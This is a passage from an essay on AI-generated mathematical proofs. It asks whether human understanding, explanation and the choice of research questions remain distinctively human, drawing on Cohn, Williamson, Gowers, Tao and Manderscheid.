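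These objections do not undermine the weaker conclusion that a proof is worth much more once people understand it. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) recalls trying for years to solve a sphere-packing problem before Maryna Viazovska solved it. Her solution opened several lines of research to which he could contribute. A file of Lean code would have settled the question without giving him ideas to build on. Cohn also cites Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which has had little influence because others could not follow it. This comparison is less useful because experts also dispute whether Mochizuki's proof is correct, whereas a proof checked in Lean would not raise that doubt.

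Several critics think mathematicians are partly to blame for the emphasis on answers over understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich who also replied to the statement, points out that universities judge young mathematicians by their publication lists. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, says the profession has not nurtured students and ideas with the care that the medallists describe. Companies trying to solve famous problems are therefore pursuing a goal that mathematicians themselves rewarded, although this does not refute Thurston.

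### Whether AI can supply the understanding

Cohn wrote in September that AI systems were much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Poor explanations have already become less of an obstacle. People working with AI shortened the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros to three pages in a few weeks, and Anthropic's staff cut the Riemann proof to a tiny fraction of its length in five days. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who produced another of the Landau–Siegel proofs, told Quanta Magazine that he generally asks an AI system for the main ideas of AI papers rather than reading them directly. He then tries to fill in the details himself and asks more questions when he gets stuck.

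Other results have been harder to explain. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two results that Levent Alpöge announced in 2026. Mathematicians quickly understood the first, the Jacobian counterexample, which showed that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The second, a month later, was huge progress on Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians got no indication of how that progress had come about. A short proof can also be obscure, so length is a poor measure of how much people have learned. A better test is whether somebody can give a talk about the proof and answer questions, which Tao suggested at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

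Even a perfect explanation would leave the reader with work to do. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and began by looking at the differences between successive cubes:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He noticed that repeated differences of nth powers always end in a constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He did not prove the theorem, but discovering the pattern himself helped him understand difference sequences much better when he later met them in class. He could have got the rule from a machine in a second, but he would probably have learned less. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI similarly said at Stanford that people might outsource thinking within a few years, but that "you have to do the understanding for yourself".

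This makes understanding one of the tasks that count only if a particular person does them, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that machines will produce better results. People can, however, compare explanations. Researchers could give one group of students an AI system's explanation of a new proof and another group a mathematician's, then test which group can use the method on a new problem. If the AI's students did better, mathematicians would have lost their lead in explaining too, but the students would still have had to learn the method themselves.

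### Who asks the questions

Speakers at the Stanford symposium broadly agreed that choosing which questions matter was still a human job. David Manderscheid of the University of Tennessee makes the same claim in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026). His example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to ask whether so few measurements could be enough, and Manderscheid believes current AI models would not have come up with that question.

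He may be right, but he offers no way to test his claim, and AI systems already propose some questions. GPT-5.4 chose the topic of the Chan–Lam project, and some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the problems in the October release. A computer can easily generate unlimited new conjectures about whole numbers, so the skill is in recognising the few that will lead to further results.

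Asking good questions depends partly on knowing what people care about. Doctors wanted faster scans because children could not lie still in the machine, and a mathematician who knew this had a reason to look for a method that used fewer measurements. But a model can learn what people care about from what they write, so humans may not always ask better questions.

Researchers could test Manderscheid's claim by training a model only on text from before the invention of compressed sensing and asking it for promising questions about medical imaging. The model would have to rank the right question near the top of its list, because including it somewhere among ten thousand others would prove little.
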